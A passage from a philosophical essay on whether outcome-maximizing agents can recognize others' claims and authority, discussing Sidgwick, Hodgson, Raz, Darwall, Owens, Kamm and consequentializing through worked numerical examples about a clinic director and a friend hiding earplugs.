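Patients can also respond to what they expect the director to do, before any scandal. Suppose they know that she always does what is best, and can work out what that will lead her to do. Then the 15 stay away before she has overridden any refusal. (Assume that the five who refuse are not among them.) By the time she considers each refusal, the 15 have already gone, so overriding it loses nothing more and gains 20. She overrides all five and finishes with 950. Each decision was the best one open to her when she made it, but a director whom patients knew to be bound by their refusals would have finished with 1,000.

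An outcome-optimizer could foresee this. It could fit the drips with locks and give the patients the keys, and it would then conform to their refusals because it had no choice. Or it could change its own character so that a refusal settled the matter for it. It would then no longer be an outcome-optimizer, because it would sometimes pass up the option with the highest expected value without considering it. Pettit and Railton defend a person who has a consequentialist standard but need not choose each act by it. Their "yes" is therefore about an agent that an outcome-optimizer might have good reason to become.

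### Secret exceptions

The right-hand column of the table shows the difficulty for all these views. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes critics who raise the corresponding worry about killing. Explaining the wrongness of killing only by its effects on other people gives no reason against a killing that has no such effects. The critics also want the explanation to have more to do with the person killed. Likewise, in the clinic, the reason against overriding the five patients is how fifteen others would react, and the five matter only as a possible source of scandal.

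Sidgwick accepted the consequence. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Lycan (1987), in *Consciousness*, jokes that he firmly believes in a form of act-utilitarianism but that the principle of utility forbids him to say so. Sidgwick did not think every utilitarian society would need such secrets. Piper, in *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, explains that in Sidgwick's ideal community, whose members are all in effect act-utilitarians, nobody could know what someone had done without also knowing why. A director in that community would have few secrets to keep, but actual directors have patients who are not utilitarians.

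Pettit could give a better answer. He argues that a good like friendship doesn't depend on what its recipient believes at the time. If you learn years later that a colleague was acting as your friend all along, you learn of something you already had. Similarly, patients whom the director secretly overrides lack her respect whether or not they ever find out. The other 95 lack it too, since she let them decide only because she agreed with them. If having her respect is worth *r* units to each patient, a policy of honouring refusals yields 1,000 + 100*r*, which beats secret overriding whenever *r* is more than 1. That threshold seems low, since it is a tenth of the value of a single visit.

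The answer works less well for a single decision. If the director is asking herself whether to override this patient tonight, she isn't the sort of person who treats refusals as final, and holding back once won't make her so. The value of respect gives her a reason to become someone who doesn't ask, though holding back might help a little as practice. That value can also be outweighed. If overriding gained 300 units per patient instead of 20, *r* would have to be more than 15. Pettit accepts this, saying that even a friend's help holds only where other options don't outweigh it. He also takes respect to be an agent-neutral good, which leaves him open to Darwall's objection about trading one interference for another. The director would have a reason to override one of her patients if that got other clinics to respect many more.

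### Keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good

Suppose the director has successfully bound herself and now faces a refusal. The treatment is certain to help, nobody will ever know if she overrides the refusal, and one lapse won't damage her character. She honours the refusal anyway. The act-utilitarian J. J. C. Smart would call this rule-worship. Smart (1956) contrasts "extreme" utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, with "restricted" utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results. He could see why someone who wants good results would usually follow a good rule, but not why she would follow it when she knows breaking it will do more good.

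She might reply, "But suppose everyone did the same?" Smart, following A. K. Stout, distinguishes two things this could mean. It may mean that her overriding a refusal would cause other doctors to do so. That would be a bad consequence of her act, but she would set no example if she acted in secret. Or it may mean only that things would go badly if all doctors did it. But they won't all do it, and it is unclear why someone who cares about results should give weight to results that won't happen.

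Derek Parfit argued similarly against David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it can be rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to try to enslave the other. The other's only way to stay free may be to become someone who ignores threats. But if a threat comes anyway, ignoring it may get them both killed. Parfit concludes that a disposition can benefit the person who has it even when it is not rational to act on it. Gauthier was concerned with self-interest, but the point applies to the director too. She benefits from being trustworthy because patients can see that she is, and honouring tonight's refusal, which nobody will hear about, adds nothing to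 that benefit.

A defender can rightly say that a director who makes exceptions whenever it is safe never had the disposition, and so she can't get its benefits without sometimes doing less good than she could. But this doesn't make those acts right by her own standard. A teaching *Summary* (2015), reprinted from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 15* (2009), gives the example of parents who love their children. They will sometimes give their own child a small benefit when they could have given a stranger a much larger one. The world is better with such parents in it, yet an act-utilitarian has to say that they act wrongly on those occasions. If the director thinks of refusals in this way, she must regard honouring tonight's refusal as a mistake that it is good to be disposed to make, whereas someone who recognizes the patient's claim doesn't think honouring it is a mistake.

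### Whether act-utilitarians can rely on each other

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than following ordinary moral rules, even if people never misapplied it. Sumner's critical notice of the book, also titled "Consequences of Utilitarianism" (1969), sets out one version of the argument. Smith is an act-utilitarian who always applies his principle correctly. Nobody else in his society accepts the principle, but they all know that he does, understand its implications, and don't criticize him for it. Hodgson's thesis is that Smith will still sometimes fail to do what has the best consequences, because everyone knows how he decides. A neighbour who would have left her house key with a man of his word may not leave it with Smith, because he would lend it to anyone with a greater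 need. The clinic director loses her fifteen patients in much the same way.

The other version concerns a society in which everybody is an act-utilitarian and everybody knows it. In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Piper explains that the reasons for keeping a promise there are circular. A person will do what she promised only if that is best, and it is best only if the other party expects it. But the other party has no reason to expect it without already having reason to think she will do it.

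Suppose that the director promises to leave a patient's drip alone, and that breaking the promise would gain 20. If the patient is counting on the promise, breaking it also does 30 units of harm by upsetting her plans. If she isn't, it does none. Writing *e* for the patient's confidence that the director will keep her word, the director will keep it when

$$30e > 20, \quad \text{that is, when } e > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

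The patient can make the same calculation. If she is fully confident that the director will keep the promise, the director will keep it, and if she has no confidence, the director will break it. Her expectation turns out to be correct either way, and neither she nor the director can tell from the act-utilitarian principle which situation they are in.

Peter Singer replied in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972) that telling the truth has a small built-in advantage, because there is only one way for a statement to be true and many ways for it to be false. Suppose a stranger asks you which of *n* buses goes to the station. She takes the bus you name with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If you tell her the truth, she gets there with probability *q*. If you name a wrong bus, she gets there with probability (1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1). The truth is better whenever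 *q* > 1/*n*, so with ten buses you have a reason to be honest even if she is very sceptical. But many questions have just two answers, as the *Summary* points out. With two buses, *q* has to be more than one half, so you have no reason either way if she has no idea whether to believe you.

Singer treated a promise as a sincere statement of what the speaker expects to do. On this view, act-utilitarians can make promises if they can believe each other. The *Summary* objects that this makes promises more like predictions. "I will come if it still seems best" is less useful to someone making plans than "I promise to come". Singer added that promising is a valuable practice and that supporting it gives people a reason to keep their word. But a single broken promise does very little damage to the practice, so this reason may be weak. Hodgson replied that people who formed the habit of keeping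 promises regardless would partly have given up act-utilitarianism.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a shorter reply in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians know only what he puts in the description of the example. Real people know much more, including how others have behaved before. Lewis was not a consequentialist himself, as Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), so he had no stake in rescuing utilitarianism. Piper objects to the appeal to precedent, which Allan Gibbard also made. If two act-utilitarians have a record of keeping agreements, they can expect each other to keep the next one, but Hodgson asked how they could have acquired that record.

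This is a good objection if the society has to start from nothing, but no actual society does. People who became act-utilitarians tomorrow would bring their old habits and expectations with them, so *e* would start close to 1 and the director would keep her promise. Lewis therefore seems right that act-utilitarians could rely on each other in ordinary matters. But precedent doesn't help when breaking a promise would do more good than disappointing somebody would do harm. If overriding the patient would gain 40, the director will do it even if the patient trusts her completely, and a patient who knows this won't trust her. Ordinary promises have exceptions too, but people mostly want a promise for the cases where the other person would be somewhat better off, or would do somewhat more good, by breaking it.

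### Error and assurance

Consequentialists have given two different reasons for not calculating case by case, and they come apart as an agent gets better at calculating. One is human error. Suppose that when the director thinks a patient would benefit from being overruled, she is right with probability *q*. If she is right, overriding gains 20, and if she is wrong it costs 30. It is worth doing on average only when

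$$20q - 30(1 - q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.6$$

A director who is right half the time should not override refusals, however sure she feels, but one who is right nine times in ten gains 15 units per override and has no such reason to hold back. Hare accepted this implication. He imagined an "archangel" with superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would not need intuitive principles and could do all his moral thinking at the critical level. Similarly, if Rob defers to Fatima only because he knows little about ears, a degree in audiology should make him less deferential, although nothing about Fatima or her refusal has changed.

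The other reason, assurance, need not weaken in this way. The patients who stay away from the clinic may not doubt the director's judgment but may want to decide for themselves, and even a director known to be right every time will overrule them when she thinks it best. Hodgson's argument supports this, because he assumed that his utilitarians make no mistakes. Greater ability can weaken this reason in other ways, though. A cleverer director may be better at keeping secrets, and some of the missing patients might come back if they thought her infallible. The assurance argument holds only as long as patients care about having the last word and can tell whether they have it. Pettit's version doesn't require that they can tell, but it does require respect to be worth a good deal.

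### Claims as useful shorthand

Some consequentialists would not mind if all these defences fell short of recognizing claims. On their view, saying that Fatima has a claim is convenient shorthand for saying that overruling people in such matters nearly always does harm. Once everyone understands this, they think, nothing valuable is lost if nobody recognizes claims in any deeper sense. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), Smart treats moral rules as rules of thumb and is ready to give up common moral opinions that conflict with utility. Richard Arneson's paper *Against Rights* takes a similar view. In his *Description of Research*, he says he has always resisted the idea that a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. Even Frey, introducing a book about the dispute, remarks that it isn't clear what "cash value" moral rights have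 in a rigorously consequentialist ethic.

This view is stronger than its critics tend to allow. If Fatima keeps her hearing and her friends, and people hardly ever interfere with her, it is hard to say what is missing from her life. The view can also explain why claims seem to be more than shorthand. Thomas Nagel says in *Types of Intuition*, in the London Review of Books, that people sense limits on what may be done to a person before they have weighed any costs and benefits, even though one can construct more or less plausible consequentialist cases for strict legal rules that protect those limits. A follower of Hare would reply that a good upbringing would produce exactly this feeling. If children would grow up to have it whether or not claims were more than shorthand, the feeling is poor evidence that they are.

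Pettit gives a consequentialist reason to think that something is lost when Rob regards Fatima's claim as shorthand. If being respected is itself good for Fatima, and Rob can respect her only by leaving the decision to her because it is hers, then he deprives her of that good even if he leaves the keys alone. A defender of the shorthand view can deny that this good is worth much once her security is guaranteed in other ways. That may be right about someone who cares only about not being interfered with. But the view is also awkward to publicize, because a patient who learns that her doctor regards respecting her "no" as a rule of thumb has a good reason to go to another clinic.

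## Accounts on which value itself grounds authority

The patient who changes clinics wants a doctor who treats her refusal as settling the matter, and a doctor who thinks only in terms of value might still be able to offer her that. Joseph Raz held that every reason for action depends on value, and that value can give one person real authority over what another does. If he is right, a doctor who honours a refusal when overriding it would do more good may simply be doing what she has reason to do. She needn't regard her choice as a mistake that results from a useful disposition.

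### Reasons not to act on reasons

Raz starts from the exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore lists the many things Raz hoped to explain with it, including promises, consent, decisions, oaths, deference to experts, and obedience to judges and umpires.

An obligation, on this account, consists of an ordinary reason to do something and an exclusionary reason that rules out some of the competing reasons. Heuer gives the example of promising to meet a friend for lunch and then hearing that the neighbours are having a nice brunch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the lunch is worth 3, the promise adds 1 and the brunch is worth 5. If every reason counted, the brunch would outweigh the lunch by 5 to 4. But the promise excludes the pleasures of brunch as reasons for breaking it, which leaves nothing to weigh against the lunch. The promise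 doesn't exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, so if that is worth 10, it outweighs the lunch. An obligation can therefore be weak and still differ in kind from a preference.

The excluded reasons remain good reasons. Heuer discusses a parent who has promised to choose a school purely in the child's interests. If the best school is expensive and far away, the parent should choose it, but the fees and the long commute are still burdens. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of a drug can still acknowledge that it would have helped.

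Exclusion as Raz first describes it only rules out acting *for* certain reasons, so it doesn't explain how someone can violate an obligation by forgetting it. Heuer, developing an objection by Ezequiel Monti, imagines a doctor, Sophie, who has to run several tests before an operation and forgets one. Sophie has violated her obligation, but not for an excluded reason, since people don't forget things for reasons. Heuer's solution is to consider a person who knows all her reasons and reasons correctly. This person knows which reasons she may not act on, so from her point of view she ought to do whatever the others favour, and Sophie failed to do that. The obligation is now a standard for conduct as well as for motives, but it still doesn't require any particular motive for compliance. Heuer says you may keep your lunch promise purely for the fun of it. Rob could likewise satisfy a reason of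 this kind by conforming to Fatima's claim without recognizing it.

### Why follow somebody else's directions

Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers with the normal justification thesis, which says that A normally has authority over B if B would comply better with the reasons he already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons himself. Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Raz adds an independence condition, which limits this authority to matters where it is better for B to act on the right reasons than to decide for himself.

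A directive that binds B replaces some of his own reasons and doesn't just join them on the scales. Suppose a hill-walker judges correctly 70 percent of the time whether a slope is safe, and his guide judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, then in 100 cases there will be about 27 in which she is right and he is wrong, and 7 in which it is the other way round. When they disagree, she is right with probability

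$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

If he follows her only when he agrees with her, he is relying on his own judgment and gets 70 slopes right, whereas he gets 90 right if he always follows her. He does better by not reconsidering her judgments, even though he will sometimes ignore a sound judgment of his own.

The thesis's implications for Fatima are less clear. Her doctors know more about ears than she does, so without the independence condition they might have authority over her concerts. Raz can say that it is better for her to decide this matter herself. That denies the doctors authority, but it doesn't give her any authority over Rob. He might comply better with his reasons for looking after her if he did as she said, because she knows her own life. But then her authority over him would last only as long as she was the better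 judge, and she might not be if Rob were an audiologist.

### The expert nobody has to obey

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, sets out a counterexample that Darwall published in *Ethics* in 2010. Darwall has prudential reasons to provide for his retirement, apart from anything he owes other people. Suppose he would comply with them better if he treated a financial expert's instructions as orders. The thesis then seems to give her authority over him. Yet she has no standing to order him to do anything, and if he ignores her he may be foolish but hasn't wronged her. McBride points out that Darwall doesn't need his own theory to reach this result, because Raz himself said that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey, and the example contains no such duty.

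Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, calls this another case of the wrong kind of reason. He agrees with Raz that real authority gives people exclusionary reasons, but thinks it does so because those people are accountable to whoever has the authority. Star and Delmas discuss his example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that tells him he must get out of bed. He might do well to treat the recording as an order, but the clock has no authority over him. He thinks a person he hired to stand by the bed and say the same thing would have no authority over him either.

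Raz replied in the same volume of *Ethics*. He agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she meets the condition in his thesis. In his view, she is an authority on what to believe. Once she has named a pension fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so he gains nothing further by obeying her. A legislator who tells drivers which side of the road to keep to differs from the expert because there was no right side until she chose one. McBride draws two principles from the reply. First, if an instruction leaves two people knowing the same thing about some matter, then under the thesis neither has authority over the other in that matter. Second, a person can be subject to someone's authority only if he can know that she knows better. Placani (2021) also treats this "knowability" as crucial to Raz's account.

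By the reasoning in Raz's reply, the mountain guide loses her authority as soon as she has spoken and the walker believes her, so the thesis covers far fewer cases than it seemed to. The reply also doesn't seem to deal with Darwall's condition that the person advised would do better by treating the expert's instructions as orders, as well as believing them. A man can be convinced about a pension fund and still put off filling in the form for ten years. If only the feeling of being under orders will get him to do it, he would do better to obey the expert even though he already knows what she knows.

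Star and Delmas consider a similar case and side with Raz. In their example, a man hires a life coach to improve his discipline. They think the coach's order to get up at seven binds him, although nobody would blame him morally for staying in bed. They suspect that people who share Darwall's intuition are influenced by how rarely anyone knows what is best for another adult. They wouldn't find it odd to call a teacher an authority over a student if she knew exactly what was best for him and he had good grounds to trust her.

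One could object that the student and the man with the coach agreed to take instructions, and that a stranger with equally good information about them would have no such authority. Star and Delmas reply that the stranger may lack authority because trust in him isn't well grounded, not because there is no contract. This is possible, but a stranger can earn trust. If he turned up every week for a year and was right every time, it would be sensible to listen to him, but it still isn't obvious that anyone would have to answer to him for not listening.

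Star and Delmas also suggest that even the alarm clock might have practical authority, if its directives reliably make people act on reasons they already have. They can use the word that way, but someone who ignores an alarm clock doesn't owe it an apology, so Bella's authority over her foot and Fatima's over her hearing must be of a different kind.

### Explaining authority or presupposing it

Raz would probably have accepted that last point. According to Star and Delmas, he denied that practical authority involves a standing to hold people accountable. He thought he was explaining the power to impose new duties, which governments claim over citizens and parents over children, while Darwall was concerned with who may demand that people perform duties they already have. McBride quotes Raz as allowing that his account might be incomplete, though Raz didn't think Darwall's additions would improve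 it.

Star and Delmas think Raz and Darwall are talking about the same thing, since each claims to explain the ordinary concept of authority, and if Raz's thesis is true, Darwall must be wrong that nothing outside his circle of concepts can establish authority. Star and Delmas also object that the wrong-kind-of-reason argument will persuade only people who have already accepted Darwall's starting point, so they prefer to argue about cases.

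The traffic case seems to support Darwall, though one would expect it to suit Raz. Drivers already owe each other reasonable care. The legislator's rule settles what care requires on this road, and someone who drives on the wrong side has to answer to the people he endangers. The legislator's superior position explains why she gets to specify the duty, but not why drivers owe it to anyone. The financial expert is also in a superior position, but she lacks authority because Darwall doesn't owe it to her, or perhaps to anyone, to save for his old age. This supports Darwall's view, as Star and Delmas report it, that the normal justification thesis is plausible only where relations of accountability already exist. If so, the thesis can be used to identify who may direct people who already answer to each other, but not to explain why they do.

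### Powers that exist because they are worth having

Raz has another route from value to authority, and it is much closer to consent and refusal. He thinks people have normative powers, the moral counterpart of Hohfeld's legal powers. Promising is the usual example. The argument, as Heuer presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. It is good for people to be able to bind themselves to each other at will, because this lets them form special relationships.
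2. Nobody has this ability unless using it properly really does create an obligation.
3. People have the ability because it is good that they have it, within limits that its value determines.
4. So a proper promise creates an obligation, even if this particular promise, or the act promised, has no value of its own.

The power is valuable even if some uses of it aren't. One could argue in the same way that it is good for Fatima to be able to open or close her affairs to other people. If she says "fine, hide them", Rob is free to hide them, and if she says "no", he isn't, whether or not she has chosen well. Unlike the normal justification thesis, this argument doesn't require her to know more than Rob about anything.

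Step 3 is the weak point. The villagers in the earlier example would be healthier if their doctor had the authority to forbid smoking, but that doesn't give her the authority. Similarly, it would be good to be able to fly, but that doesn't make us able to. Raz's defenders can reply that flying depends on biology, whereas a normative power consists of facts about reasons, which on their view depend on value anyway. This is a fair answer to the comparison with flying, but a less satisfying one about the doctor, whose power would also consist of facts about reasons. They would have to argue that her power isn't valuable enough once we count what the villagers would lose by it. That is plausible, but it makes her lack of authority depend on how those losses compare with the gains in health.

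*Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?* describes two other accounts of promising that avoid this step. On both, a promise only triggers reasons people already had, either to maintain a useful practice or to avoid disappointing expectations they have raised. Raz adopts neither account, so he can't explain the obligation to keep a promise by the harm that breaking it does to the practice or to somebody's plans.

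The value of being able to make promises doesn't explain why there is a reason to keep any particular promise, or how strong that reason is. Heuer reports that by 2022 Raz had added the restriction that a promise binds only if the promisee has some interest in its being kept. Otherwise the obligation would be a reason with no weight, defeated even by the trouble of getting out of a chair, and Raz thought there could be no such reasons. The interest can be slight, but it also explains what the promise excludes. If I promise to come to lunch, your interest in my coming is supposed to prevail over my own inclinations, not just compete with them. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, argues that Raz had never given a convincing argument for treating promises as protected reasons, but that his late work supplied the materials for one by making assurance to the promisee the point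 of promising.

Heuer thinks the appeal to a valuable power answers Kiesewetter's objection about the father and the liquorice stick his children don't like, because the value no longer has to belong to the act of buying it. But under Raz's later restriction, the father has an obligation only if the children have some interest in his buying it. If they have none, Raz has to say they have no claim to the liquorice, whereas Kiesewetter's intuition was that they can still demand it. People who share that intuition will think Raz has made the children's claim depend too much on what is good for them.

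Heuer also considers whether Raz can explain who may demand that an obligation be met. She says that the promisee may, because the promisor owes the obligation to her, and that others may do so on her behalf. This is surely right, but it assumes, without explaining, that the obligation is owed to her. The explanation has to lie in step 1, where the valuable ability is the ability to bind oneself *to another person*. Raz can therefore explain why people have authority over each other by the value of their having it, provided he doesn't also have to explain what that authority is in terms of value.

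### Wanting authority for its own sake

Owens, in *Shaping the normative landscape*, makes that provision the centre of his theory. Most philosophers have assumed that people care about promises and consent because they want to control, or at least predict, what others will do. Owens thinks people also value, for its own sake, being able to decide who has to do what. Taylor's (2013) review of the book, also titled *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, describes four such "normative interests". An authority interest is an interest in having the power to accept promises that bind the person who makes them. A permissive interest, which consent serves, is an interest in controlling by declaration what wrongs us. People also have an interest in the obligations that make up friendships and similar relationships, and an interest in deciding, through forgiveness, when blame is still in order.

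On this view, Fatima's interest in finding her keys on the hook is distinct from her interest in being the one who decides whether someone wrongs her by taking them. She might care a good deal about the second even on a night when she doesn't plan to go out.

Taylor illustrates Owens's view with T. M. Scanlon's example of a spendthrift friend who promises to repay a loan. The lender never believes him, doesn't care about the money and would perhaps be better off without it. Scanlon's theory bases the obligation on the lender's expectations, so it has trouble explaining why the friend should repay him. Owens can say that breaking the promise wrongs the lender even though it harms none of his interests. He calls this a bare wronging, which Raz's later restriction rules out. Owens's account can also explain why a promise doesn't bind until the promisee accepts it and why the promisee can release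 the promisor, since acceptance and release both give the promisee control.

Owens (2016) separates wronging someone from acting unreasonably. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, he imagines that he has promised to go on holiday with you and then suffers an injury. The injury is a legitimate consideration but isn't serious enough by itself to justify staying away. A rival holiday is very attractive, but his promise excludes that attraction. Taking everything together, he may be justified in breaking his promise, but he still wrongs you because he relies on considerations that he promised to set aside. Owens leaves open whether there must always be some reason to do what one has an obligation to do, and claims only that the obligation makes sense of doing it.

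Taylor likes the theory but doubts that it needs normative interests to explain bare wrongings. People can follow a social practice only if they can tell whether others are following it, so its rules have to be fairly coarse and will sometimes require an act that benefits nobody. Owens's example is a father who has lost interest in his adult children but ought to keep in touch anyway. Even if the children don't care either, the ordinary duties of a father still apply to him, and the general usefulness of such duties may be enough to explain this. Victor Tadros goes further in an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, rejecting both instrumentalist accounts of normative powers and accounts based on normative interests.

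Darwall will also say that Fatima's interest in having authority over her keys is only a reason to want her to have it. Owens partly meets this worry about wishing by holding that such powers are real only where people's customs recognize them. The interest then explains why people keep up the custom, and the custom gives Fatima the power. But Arnold's question about why a useful practice should bind him applies to the custom too.

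### An ideal of justifying oneself to others

Paletta's reply to Darwall depends on there being a second-personal value. In *How to Overcome Strawson's Point*, he proposes one such value, the ideal of acting justifiably towards others, as the foundation of morality. The ideal comes from contractualism, the view that right action conforms to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Paletta thinks it captures what contractualists care about better than Darwall's more formal foundation does.

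Suppose Rob could get five other people to act justifiably towards their friends by treating Fatima unjustifiably tonight. Someone who holds this ideal as Paletta intends would see that Rob would fail to live up to it with Fatima, and that he couldn't make this up to her by improving the conduct of strangers. It would be easy to misuse the ideal by treating justifiable action as simply a good thing to have more of, in which case Rob should treat Fatima unjustifiably.

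How much the ideal explains depends on what "justifiably towards Fatima" means. It could mean that a good justification exists, which Rob could state to anyone, so Fatima has no special standing. Or it could mean that Rob owes the justification to Fatima, which makes her standing part of the ideal. Paletta needs the second meaning. His view needn't be empty as a result, because one can explain why people should care about a relationship without defining it in other terms. But Darwall could accept most of this and say that Paletta has described why it is attractive to be inside the circle of second-personal concepts.

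### What an outcome-optimizer could adopt

The normal justification thesis gives an outcome-optimizer the least trouble. If all its reasons are reasons to bring about good outcomes, it can ask whether following the guide would bring about better ones, and it will often follow her. But it can do this without excluding any reasons. It can treat her verdict as evidence, work out that she is right in 79 percent of their disagreements, and also consider that it has just seen the snow move. It will also keep to the legislator's side of the road because it expects other drivers to do the same, but on a road it knows to be empty, it will drive wherever is best.

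It can admire normative powers too, as it can any useful practice, but it still has to decide whether to respect one particular use of such a power. In the original example, letting Fatima go to the concert scored −5 and hiding the keys scored −4, so Rob hid them. Now suppose that, as Owens suggests, it is worth a lot to Fatima that hiding them would wrong her, say 50. She has this authority whether Rob respects it or flouts it. The scores become 45 and 46, and he still hides the keys. If *s* is the value of her having the authority, and she has it whichever act he chooses, then for every act *a*

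$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\bigl(V(o) + s\bigr) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o) + s$$

Adding the same amount to every option never changes which one ranks highest. Her authority could affect Rob's choice only if he thought that hiding the keys might weaken the custom, or counted the flouting itself as bad.

Raz (2010) holds in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* that people have reason to respect what is valuable as well as to engage with it, which gives an agent that follows him another option. On this wide reading, Rob can respect the value of Fatima's authority by letting her decision stand, without asking whether flouting it would reduce her authority. Raz's account of powers and Owens's account of interests both seem to need something like this to guide Rob when he is standing in front of the hook. Paletta's ideal needs it from the beginning, because an agent that promotes the ideal as an outcome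 will sacrifice Fatima's claim for the sake of the five strangers.

The wide reading is not enough by itself for Rob to recognize a claim. People can respect an old building by refusing to knock it down, but the building cannot give them permission to demolish it. If Rob respects Fatima's hearing in this way, he will guard it against her as readily as against anyone else. To recognize her claim, he has to respect her power to decide about her hearing, which includes consenting to having her earplugs hidden and going to the concert without them.

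## Writing claims into the ranking of outcomes

It may be simpler for an outcome-optimizer to count disrespect as a bad result than to learn to respect things. In Rob's last calculation, hiding the keys scored 46 and letting Fatima go scored 45. If he also assigns −2 to flouting her authority, hiding the keys falls to 44, so he leaves them on the hook. He still picks the option with the highest expected value, and has only added to what he counts as bad in an outcome.

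Philosophers call this move consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for it, which is to take the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Brown admits that this can make consequentialists frustrating to argue with, because when an opponent offers a counterexample about someone's rights, they add rights to the list of things that make outcomes better or worse.

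### Counting everybody's violations

In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a "goal rights system", in which respect for rights is one of the goals by which we evaluate states of the world. Gotoh describes it as a pluralistic system that balances different kinds of value. In Sen's main example, a woman can warn a man that a gang plans to beat him up only if she breaks into somebody else's room to find out where he has gone. An absolute ban on violating rights would rule out the break-in, but in Sen's system she can weigh it against the beating.

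In the simplest version, every violation is equally bad, whoever commits it:

$$V(o) = W(o) - k\,N(o)$$

Here *W* covers welfare and any other goods, *N*(*o*) is the number of violated claims in outcome *o*, and *k* is the badness of each violation.

Darwall's case of A, B and C shows the limit of this approach. Suppose that seeing Rob hide Fatima's keys would shock another man into not hiding his own friend's keys. Then *N* is 1 whatever Rob does, and *k* drops out of the comparison however large it is. Under this ranking, Rob should hide Fatima's keys if the other friend has a slightly better ticket. If the shock would deter two such men, he should hide them even if doing so is considerably worse in other ways.

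Robert Nozick called the view that we should merely minimize rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights should instead be side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations.

### The paradox of deontology

The optimizer can reasonably reply that if violations are so bad, it seems perverse to insist on a course that leads to more of them. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Bruns (2021) observes that deontological constraints match widely shared intuitions, although they forbid harming innocent people even to prevent greater harms of the same type.

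*In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, Voorhoeve's (2009) interview with Frances Kamm, describes a standard case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Many people judge that you must not. In the pure form of the paradox, five murderers are each about to kill somebody, and you can stop them only by killing a sixth person yourself. Many people still judge that you must not, even though killing that person would result in one murder instead of five.

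Kamm answers that the optimizer should consider what others may do to people, not just what happens to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, it would be permissible to kill any of the six in such circumstances, and everyone would be less inviolable. If it isn't permissible, the five die, but they keep their status as people whom nobody is entitled to use in that way. A murder violates this status without lowering it, so a permission to kill to minimize murders would not protect it. Thomas Nagel has cautiously endorsed this answer, and Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, counts inviolability among Kamm's most powerful themes.

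Shelly Kagan replied that inviolability is only one kind of status. If we may kill one person to prevent more killings, people are less inviolable but more "saveable", because we may do more to rescue them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people who are less inviolable need not have a lower status overall, since something else may raise it. Kamm could insist that a person's worth depends on inviolability, but Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this would beg the question against anyone who doubts the constraint against such killing. He adds that common sense forbids torturing one orphaned newborn to stop the torture of five others, although newborns are not yet the rational beings whose status Kamm describes.

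Kagan's objection is hard to answer without favouring one side. Even if Kamm's answer were right, it would be of little use to an outcome-optimizer. If Fatima keeps her status whatever anyone does to her, its value adds the same amount to each of Rob's options, just as the value of her authority did, so it doesn't affect how he ranks them. To include a constraint in his ranking, Rob has to change whose violations he counts.

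### A penalty on one's own violations

Suppose each agent has a ranking of its own, in which its own violations count extra:

$$V_i(o) = W(o) - L\,n_i(o)$$

where *n*ᵢ(*o*) is the number of violations that agent *i* commits in outcome *o*. Rob loses *L* if he hides Fatima's keys and nothing if another man hides somebody else's. With a reasonably large *L*, he now leaves her keys alone in Darwall's case.

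The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander should presumably prefer one broken promise to two. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so Douglas Portmore and others think he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* explains that, on this kind of theory, agents should bring about whichever outcome they ought to prefer.

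Pettit, in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, thinks this sort of relativity has a drawback. If I judge it right for anyone in my position to leave other people's keys alone, I have a reason to prefer that anyone in that position does so. Sometimes the best way to satisfy this preference is to take some keys myself, and I can't refuse merely because the person taking them would be me. He concludes that "right" would have to work like "prudent". You can agree that it is prudent for me to save for my old age without thereby having any reason to want me to do it. Pettit considers this drawback substantial but not necessarily decisive. It seems rather serious for claims, since Fatima could then agree that it is right for Rob to leave her keys alone without thereby having any reason to prefer that he does.

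Kamm has argued that counting one's own violations also gives the wrong result when they occur at different times. Suppose a man has poisoned five people and can get the antidote only by killing a sixth. He will have committed one murder if he kills the sixth person and five if he does not, so *V*ᵢ favours killing. To avoid this, the ranking has to be relative to times as well as agents, so that what he does now counts for more than what he did earlier.

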